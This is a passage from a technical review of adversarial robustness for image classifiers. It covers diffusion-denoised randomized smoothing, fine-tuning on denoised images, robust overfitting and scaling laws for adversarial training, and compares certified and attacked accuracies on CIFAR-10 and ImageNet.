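A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, then blends that estimate with the current noisy image and fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy image. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate and pass it to the classifier.

Their main reason is accuracy. The noisy image contains all the information the system has about the original, and adding fresh noise can only destroy some of it. With $\sigma=1.0$, a single denoising step gave blurry but mostly faithful images, while the full process gave sharp, realistic images with invented details that sometimes belonged to a different class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over many steps, so the denoised image can differ substantially from the clean one.

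Denoising in a single step also keeps the computation manageable, since running hundreds of steps on each noisy copy would be impractical. On an A100 graphics card, the denoiser and classifier together processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

However, Carlini and colleagues found that several denoising steps can beat one if the process adds no fresh noise. They tried a deterministic procedure that runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. At $\sigma=1.0$, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and from 50.8% to 54.0% for a vision transformer (ViT) first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet.

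The extra deterministic steps may well help because they produce sharper images, closer to the ones the classifier was trained on. This would also explain why the Wide-ResNet gained much more than the ViT, which already coped better with blurry images. The information argument cannot explain the improvement, because the extra steps don't add information about the original image either.

### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

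Carlini and colleagues' best systems combine a diffusion model, a large classifier and extra pretraining data, so their results don't show what the denoiser contributes by itself. Their CIFAR-10 experiments separate some of these effects, because the diffusion model and the Wide-ResNet were trained only on CIFAR-10. The researchers also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised training images to adapt it to the denoiser's output.

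The table below gives the best certified accuracy at each radius across $\sigma=0.25$, 0.5 and 1.0. The first two rows are the ETH Zurich figures for networks without a denoiser.

| System | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| Denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
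| Denoiser, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Denoiser, ViT | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned ViT | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

The Wide-ResNet with a denoiser is two to six points better than the noise-trained networks at every radius. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the denoiser's effect, because the noise-trained networks are much smaller. The Wide-ResNet has 36 million parameters and the diffusion model another 50 million. A fairer test would train the same Wide-ResNet directly on noisy images.

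The advantage also depends on the noise level. At $\sigma=0.25$, the Wide-ResNet with a denoiser has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than a noise-trained classifier. At $\sigma=0.5$ it has 2.9 points less, and at $\sigma=1.0$ it has 18 points less (33.2% against 51.5%). A classifier that has never been trained on denoised images does badly when they look very different from clean ones.

Fine-tuning accounts for much of the improvement at larger radii. It adds ten points to the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet matches the ViT without fine-tuning at radius 0.25 and beats it at larger radii. When both classifiers are fine-tuned, the ViT leads by 5.3 points at radius 0 and 1.7 at radius 0.5, but trails by 0.9 at radius 1.0. The ViT's larger size and extra pretraining data therefore help mainly with clean images and small perturbations, though the experiments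 do not separate these two effects.

All of these systems lose some clean accuracy. The ViT labels 97.9% of clean images correctly without smoothing. With the denoiser, its accuracy falls by about 10 points at $\sigma=0.25$ and 21 at $\sigma=0.5$, roughly the same drops as with noise training. Its smoothed accuracy is higher than that of noise-trained classifiers largely because it is more accurate before smoothing. Fine-tuning on denoised images reduces the drops to about 7 and 16 points.

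### Fine-tuning on denoised images

Fine-tuning on every denoised image can train the classifier on mislabelled examples, because at high noise levels the denoiser sometimes produces what looks like an object from another class, and the image keeps its original label. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) call such images hallucinated and try to exclude them from fine-tuning.

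FT-CADIS makes several noisy copies of each training image and denoises them. It keeps only the copies that the classifier currently labels correctly, or the most promising one if there are none. If the classifier labels every copy correctly, FT-CADIS also searches near the denoised copies for harder versions to train on, much as CAT-RS does with noisy images.

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues used the same denoiser and ViT as Carlini and colleagues. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FT-CADIS increased certified accuracy from 79.3% to 80.3% at radius 0.25 and from 35.5% to 39.9% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.7% at the lower noise level and from 81.5% to 74.9% at the higher one.

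Discarding hallucinated images explains only part of the gain. Jang and colleagues tested the components separately at $\sigma=1.0$ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Fine-tuning loss | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all denoised images | 54.4% | 28.1% | 0.633 |
| Adding the search for harder versions | 52.4% | 31.2% | 0.726 |
| Also discarding misclassified copies | 48.1% | 32.5% | 0.784 |

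Discarding hallucinated images lets the classifier certify another 13 images in 1,000 at radius 1.0 but makes it misclassify 43 more clean ones. The method treats any denoised image that the classifier gets wrong as hallucinated, so it also drops images that are merely hard. The ETH Zurich researchers raised ACR in a similar way, by ignoring hard images. Restricting the search for harder versions to images the classifier already gets right matters much more than discarding. When Jang and colleagues searched for harder versions of every image, training collapsed and accuracy fell to about 11%.

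The improvements on ImageNet are larger. This table gives certified accuracy, with the clean accuracy of the same network in brackets.

| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| SmoothAdv | 56% (65%) | 45% (55%) | 28% (42%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, no fine-tuning | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, FT-CADIS | 71.9% (81.1%) | 60.1% (77.0%) | 39.4% (66.2%) |

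The noise-training figures come from Cohen and colleagues' paper and are slightly lower than those in *Denoised Smoothing*. Both denoising systems score far higher, but they use much larger networks. Carlini and colleagues' classifier has 305 million parameters and their denoiser 552 million, while the usual noise-trained network has about 26 million. The last two rows use the same denoiser but different classifiers. The classifier that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned is smaller, with 87 million parameters, but its pretraining included two billion captioned images. Some of the ten-point gain at radius 2.0 may therefore come from the classifier rather than from FT-CADIS.

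On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues trained only about 1% of the classifier's parameters using LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$. The layer then uses $W+BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the narrow dimension is 2, the correction has 3,072 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

### Fine-tuning without a denoiser

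*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) drops the denoiser and fine-tunes a pretrained ViT on noisy images, using LoRA and similar techniques. This is noise training from a much better starting point, and it avoids running a diffusion model for every vote. On CIFAR-10, LoRA gave higher certified accuracy than fine-tuning the whole network, while training 81,000 parameters instead of 87 million. On ImageNet, it did slightly worse than a diffusion denoiser.

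Their headline result, a certified accuracy of 98.2% on CIFAR-10, is not comparable with the other figures here. Their table has columns for noise levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, but the earlier methods' accuracies in those columns are for radii of the same values, and their own entries appear to be for a radius at or near zero. Some of their certified accuracies also exceed the corresponding clean accuracies, which is impossible for a single classifier. For example, one ImageNet entry has a certified accuracy of 61.1% and a clean accuracy of 3.9%. The clean figures may describe the base network on images without noise.

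Fu and Wang's 94.6% on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1.0$ is surprisingly high even for an accuracy at radius zero, since the other systems reach only about 50%. Image size could explain the difference. The ViT normally takes 224 by 224 pixel images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. If Fu and Wang added the noise after enlarging the images, averaging each seven-by-seven block would reduce it to the equivalent of $\sigma=0.14$ on the original image. The certified radii would then also have to be divided by seven.

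### Extra data for SmoothAdv

Extra images can also help a network that learns to classify noisy images directly. Salman and colleagues tested two ways of using extra images on CIFAR-10 in their 2019 work on SmoothAdv.

"Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers" pretrained a network with SmoothAdv on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It then replaced the network's 1,000-output final layer with a new one for ten classes and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10.

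The semi-supervised training used 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had assembled for adversarial training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled each image. Each training step used a batch of either CIFAR-10 images or these newly labelled ones, which were sometimes given less weight because their labels could be wrong.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
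| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| With pretraining | 80% | 62% | 52% | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| With unlabelled images | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| With both | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

Extra data raised certified accuracy by seven percentage points at radius 0.25 and by four or five at 0.5 and 0.75. At radii of 1.0 and above, the change ranged from minus one to plus two points. Using both kinds of extra data was barely better than using one.

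Salman and colleagues tried fewer settings with pretraining (320) and with unlabelled images (240) than for plain SmoothAdv (640), so the gains at small radii do not come from a wider search. The figures at radius 0.25 evidently come from networks trained at $\sigma=0.12$, a lower noise level than most papers use. In the results that Carlini and colleagues list without that level, extra data still raises accuracy at radius 0.25 from 67.4% to 74.9%.

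Overfitting may explain the pattern. The networks that do best at small radii are trained with little noise, which leaves a larger gap between training and test accuracy on clean images for extra data to close. At the higher noise levels needed for large radii, networks fit even their training images poorly, and adding more images doesn't make them easier to fit.

Another possibility is that heavy noise hides so much of a small image that a classifier cannot recover the class, whatever its data or training. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv certifies 38% of images, CAT-RS 38.5%, FT-CADIS 39.9% and SmoothAdv with unlabelled images 40%. These systems are very different but reach almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the images set the limit. ImageNet results do not plateau in this way at radius 1.0, which fits the argument that larger images remain recognisable under more noise.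 The two explanations are compatible, and the SmoothAdv results alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### Generated images and the clean gap

More direct evidence on overfitting comes from networks that do not use smoothing. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) studied four designs of deterministic certified networks in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. Like the network from Lai and colleagues, these need no noise or sampling for their certificates.

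They added up to ten million images from a diffusion model, an approach that had already helped adversarial training. The diffusion model learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method used no outside photographs. Each pass through the data used the usual number of images, 30% real and 70% generated.

All four designs improved. The best L2 network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, and its clean accuracy from 76.6% to 81.4%. One million generated images were usually almost as useful as ten million, while training longer gave more consistent gains.

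Certified accuracy rose most for networks that had a large clean gap when trained without generated images. Altstidl and colleagues plotted this gain against the original gap and found a similar slope for each design, but different intercepts. Most of the gap disappeared after training with generated images.

In one design, SortNet, removing dropout also changed the gap directly. Dropout is a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The certified accuracies below are for an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

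| SortNet | Clean gap, real images only | Certified, real images only | Best certified with generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.2 points | 39.7% | 41.3% | 1.6 points |
| Without dropout | 12.9 points | 37.4% | 41.7% | 4.3 points |

The gain is larger without dropout mostly because the starting accuracy is lower. The final accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, and Altstidl and colleagues estimate that small changes such as a new random seed can shift accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. A large gap therefore predicts a large improvement, but not necessarily a better final network.

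The gap between clean training and test accuracy can also close without improvement on clean test images. When Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to the training data for SortNet without dropout, its clean test accuracy fell from 56.1% to about 54%. The gap nearly vanished, so clean training accuracy must have fallen much further, from about 69%. Certified accuracy still rose by four points because the network's certified radii on test images grew. In the L2 network, the radii changed little, and most of the gain in certified accuracy came from classifying more images correctly.

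If the same relationship holds for smoothed classifiers, extra data should help most at low noise levels, where the clean gap is largest. The SmoothAdv results fit this prediction, but deterministic networks never train on noisy images and may respond differently to extra data. A direct test would measure the clean and certified gaps of SmoothAdv networks at each noise level, with and without the extra images.

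## How adversarial training generalises

Noise training narrows the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images by making the training images harder to fit. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, leaves a very wide gap between training and test accuracy under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network until, under attack, it classified almost every training image correctly but only 47% of the test images. The same kind of training on MNIST gave a small gap, with a test accuracy of around 90% under attack.

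On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images peaks far below accuracy on attacked training images, then falls late in training, which widens the gap.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, using ten steps of PGD and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten after epochs 100 and 150.

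Attacked test accuracy jumped just after the first drop in the learning rate and peaked at 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while attacked training accuracy kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so neither the training curve nor the clean test curve showed this decline.

The same pattern appeared on other datasets and under L2 attacks. The table gives test accuracy under attack, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs.

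| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best epoch | Final | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 points |
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 points |

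CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The losses are smaller under L2 on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the L2 network was smaller than the L-infinity one, which may explain part of the difference.

The strength of the attack probably affects robust overfitting more than the norm does. An L2 limit of 128/255 is a weaker threat than an L-infinity limit of 8/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and worsens as the limit grows.

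Rice and colleagues continued training ImageNet networks that another group had released. The networks' accuracy fell by 22.8 points under L-infinity attacks and 31.8 points under L2 attacks. Their clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 and 23.1 points respectively, so robust overfitting may not be the only cause.

Robust overfitting shows up only on new images, whereas running PGD on the training images is enough to reveal *catastrophic overfitting*. Catastrophic overfitting can happen when training uses a one-step attack, and the network learns to resist that weak attack but not PGD.

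### The learning rate and early stopping

To test whether the drop in the learning rate causes robust overfitting, as the timing suggests, Rice and colleagues lowered the rate more gradually. The curves were smoother, but test accuracy under attack still declined, and its peak was lower than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, overfitting began before any drop. Small updates may let the network fit the training images closely, which at first improves accuracy under attack and later reduces it.

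The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured accuracy under attack on them during training, and kept the network from the best epoch. With a ResNet-18, this gave a test accuracy under attack of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% they would have got by using the test set to choose the epoch.

They compared early stopping with several standard ways of reducing overfitting, each with its best setting.

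| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with predicted labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Only the extra images clearly raised the peak. The final figure with extra images is an average over epochs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so early stopping still helped to pick a good epoch.

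These results also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, penalises the network when its output on a perturbed image differs from its output on the clean one. It seemed to improve greatly on PGD training, but much of that improvement came from stopping training early. Its reported attacked accuracy was 56.6%, which fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end. With early stopping, PGD training reached 57.7% on the same network design and against the same attack as the published TRADES result.

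Network size does not explain the decline. Very wide networks had higher test accuracy under attack than narrower ones, both at the best epoch and at the end of training, but their accuracy still fell after the best epoch.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Early stopping prevents the late-training drop in test accuracy under attack, but most of the gap between that accuracy and its training counterpart remains. Schmidt and colleagues argue that robust learning needs more data than standard learning, and prove this for a simple model.

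The data have two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred at $y\theta^*$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, while $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large and $\sigma$ is near this limit, each number alone carries little information about the class.

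One labelled example $(x,y)$ is enough for ordinary learning. The learner sets its weights to $w=yx$ and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w\cdot x'$. With high probability, this classifier's clean error is at most 1%.

If an attacker can change every number by up to a constant $\varepsilon\le 1/4$, averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples gives an attacked error of at most 1% once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer examples. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, the expected attacked error is at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, which is nearly the error rate of random guessing.

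The two sample sizes differ because random errors in the weights mostly cancel on a clean input, but an attacker can make them all add up. With $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and a $\theta^*$ whose entries are all 1 or $-1$, a classifier trained on one example gives the correct class of a clean input an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it gets roughly one input in 20,000 wrong. The attacker moves every number in the input by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the score, which reduces it by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise in the one training example, so the average score falls by about 10,200 and becomes negative.

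| Training examples | Clean error | Attacked error, $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.03% |

Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. To limit the attacker's advantage, $n$ must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, and here $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt d$.

The proof that no algorithm can avoid this requirement uses a single perturbation. Suppose the entries of $\theta^*$ are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta^*$ is a vector $\bar z$. Given these examples, new inputs from the two classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at $\bar z$ and $-\bar z$. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from inputs in the first class and adds it to inputs in the second, which centres both distributions at zero, so the learner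 cannot tell the classes apart.

The attacker can do this only if no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. With little data, the estimate's entries are small, typically around $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. As data accumulate, the entries grow towards those of $\theta^*$ and the shift becomes too large for the attacker to make. The bound contains a logarithm because the largest of $d$ random entries is somewhat bigger than a typical one.

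The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues study a second model in which every number is 1 or $-1$. A classifier can round each number back to 1 or $-1$ before using it. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed. The step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

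Experiments with real images agree with the general prediction. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than attacked accuracy did. The theorems cover only L-infinity attacks, and Schmidt and colleagues left L2 for future work. The theorems explain why attacked accuracy on new images is low, but not why it falls during training.

### When more data costs clean accuracy

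Chen and colleagues proved that the difference in clean test loss between a robust model and an ordinary one can widen with more data. This difference is not a train-test gap.

One analysis uses Gaussian data and a linear model with loss $-y\,(w\cdot x)$, where each weight must lie between $-W$ and $W$. Ordinary training gives each feature $x_j$ a weight of $W$ or $-W$, whichever has the same sign as the average of $y x_j$. Robust training does the same if that average is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ could cancel the feature's contribution.

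For one feature with a true mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and $W=1$, the table shows the robust model's clean test loss minus the ordinary model's, calculated from these rules.

| Training examples | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the stronger attacker, more data makes the ordinary model more likely to learn the feature's sign and the robust model more likely to ignore the feature, so the difference grows with every example. With the weaker attacker, the difference grows at first, then shrinks towards zero once there is enough data for the robust model to learn to use the feature. Chen and colleagues prove both patterns in general and show that the boundary between them is an attack strength equal to the size of the feature's mean.

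The result for strong attackers may have little relevance to image benchmarks. In this example, an attacker with $\varepsilon>1$ can move a typical input of one class past the midpoint between the classes, so no model could use the feature robustly. Benchmarks generally limit attackers to changes small enough that people can still recognise the image, which is closer to the weak case. The loss also measures the size of the score, not the number of mistakes, so the difference in loss can grow even if the difference in accuracy doesn't.

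### What the network memorises

In the leading explanations of robust overfitting, the network starts to fit details of the training images that do not carry over to new images, but the explanations differ on which details matter. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* lists explanations based on wrong or unsuitable labels and on the losses of individual images, and adds one based on the features that classes share.

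Some of the most direct evidence comes from following individual test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at the end of training. The final network usually still labelled the clean versions correctly. It had kept the features that identify the class, but the boundary between classes had moved closer to these images. The paper attributes this to memorised noise, which an attacker can exploit. This fits the results of Rice and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy under attack while its clean accuracy rose slightly.

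Another approach studies *stability*, meaning how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Stable training gives a small gap. In adversarial training, a small change in the weights can switch which perturbation is worst, so the gradient can jump. *PRBench* (2025) describes a 2022 analysis in which these jumps add an extra term to the bound on the gap. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound that grows with the perturbation limit and the number of training steps.

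Both trends match the experiments, but the 2025 bound assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. An upper bound can also grow even when the true gap does not.

In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that large enough networks can have almost no training error under attack and still classify new data well under attack, provided the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough. They construct these networks directly rather than training them, so the proof doesn't show that adversarial training would find them. They also conclude that some gap between training and test error under attack is unavoidable.

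### Weight averaging and generated images

Weight averaging is now a standard part of adversarial training. The trainer keeps a running average of the network's weights and tests the averaged network. With a decay rate of 0.995, each update moves the average 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, so the average mainly reflects the last few hundred updates. Averaging smooths out some of the changes that a network makes to fit particular images.

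Weight averaging has a real benefit, but its size is hard to measure. *Generalist++* (2025) cites several studies in which averaging improved accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, but notes that it often fails to improve both in ordinary adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. PGD training with weight averaging was the only method to beat the paper's own, which scored 50.45% under AutoAttack. The strongest recent systems all combine averaging with other changes, so their results do not isolate its effect.

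Generated images have made a much larger difference. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a diffusion model. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
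|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Even a 10% share raised accuracy under attack by almost six percentage points. Vision transformers may have gained more than other networks would, because they overfit easily on small datasets.

Wu and colleagues tested the network from the end of training, without early stopping, and longer training still helped. Going from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised the smaller transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5%, and going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs raised a larger one's accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%. Rice and colleagues, by contrast, had seen a decline within 200 epochs. With enough varied images, robust overfitting can therefore stop being a practical problem, although Wu and colleagues also used weight averaging and softened labels, which may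 have helped.

More data also raised clean accuracy by 17 points here. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the experiment did not include an ordinary network trained on the same mixtures.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. Apart from rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once. They then fitted the test loss with

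$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Lower-quality generated images change $B$ and $E$, so they also affect the best loss that scaling can reach.

When the generated images are good, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times larger. Earlier networks were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation.

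Their largest run used 300 million different generated images and trained the network on 500 million images in total, counting repeats and real CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 93.7% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was about 28 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was tested against a weaker attack.

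The fitted curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited perfect data. With that much data, training and test performance would be the same, so the remaining errors would not be a generalisation gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their largest run.

To find out why their best network misclassified 2,629 attacked test images, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label each one. For 727 images, too few of these labellers recognised the original class with enough confidence, so the team called the images invalid. In some, the attack had turned the object into a convincing example of another class. Excluding all 727 raised the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

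The estimated average human accuracy on the full set is 90.5%, close to the limit from the scaling laws. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because only three people took part and the estimate assumes that they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, and the scaling limit is a long extrapolation. But the invalid images show that 100% accuracy is the wrong target for this benchmark.

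### Records since 2024

Two later results are slightly higher. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| System | L-infinity, 8/255 | Clean accuracy of the same network | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | 93.7% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | 75.0% | 95.8% | 86.1% |
| MeanSparse | 75.3% | 93.6% | 87.3% |

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified networks that others had trained adversarially, including the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, without changing their weights. They measured the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training set. The modified network replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean and leaves other values unchanged. This removes small variations that an attacker could use.

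The replacement step also has zero gradient near the mean, which can make gradient-based attacks less effective. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but part of the 1.6-point gain could still come from a weaker attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on RobustBench for the L-infinity limit, but the CIFAR-10 networks in that list date from 2024 or earlier. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.6%, for a randomised network that did not use adversarial training. The attack on that network had to average its gradients over 20 random runs, so the test is too different for the figure to belong in the same ranking.

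## Smoothing and adversarial training side by side

A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same norm, radius, network design and training data. Even then, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacked accuracy is an upper bound, so the figures show which classifier is more robust only if the certified accuracy is higher. In every comparison below at a matched radius, the certified accuracy is lower.

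### Converting between norms

Most smoothing results use L2 distance, while most adversarial training results use L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ lets an attacker change all $d$ numbers in an image by $\varepsilon$, which gives a perturbation of L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. An L2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to cover every perturbation within the L-infinity limit.

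| L-infinity limit | L2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | L2 radius needed, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

The conversion is much worse in the other direction. A network that resists every L-infinity change of 8/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to length 0.03, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one input value.

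The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is therefore very hard for smoothing to certify. At $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 1.74 requires the correct class to win 99.97% of the votes. The certificate must also cover many perturbations that the L-infinity limit excludes, such as changing three of the image's numbers from 0 to 1.

The table compares CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The smoothing figures, from Salman and colleagues, are certified accuracies at an L2 radius of 1.75.

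| System | Accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 10% | Lower |
| SmoothAdv | 24% | Lower |
| SmoothAdv with unlabelled images | 25% | Lower |
| SortNet with generated images | 41.7% | Lower |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% | Upper |
| MeanSparse | 75.3% | Upper |

SortNet, whose certificate is designed for L-infinity, does much better here than any of the smoothed classifiers. At smaller limits, smoothing was competitive in 2019. One of Salman and colleagues' networks had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at 2/255, compared with 53.9% for the best single network they listed from methods that target L-infinity directly.

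### CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5

An L2 radius of 0.5 allows a closer comparison, since both methods have results there. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the *RobustBench* leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at this radius. In the table, "at least" marks certified accuracy and "at most" marks accuracy under attack.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network | Extra data |
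|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 75% | at least 43% | ResNet-110 | None |
| SmoothAdv | 76% | at least 54% | ResNet-110 | None |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 85.9% | at least 63.8% | 36 million parameters, plus 50 million in the denoiser | None |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned ViT | 91.2% | at least 65.5% | ViT, plus the same denoiser | ImageNet-21k |
| PGD training, Rice and colleagues | – | at most 71.6% | ResNet-18 | None |
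| Adversarial training, Wu and colleagues | – | at most 86.1% | Large vision transformer | Generated images |
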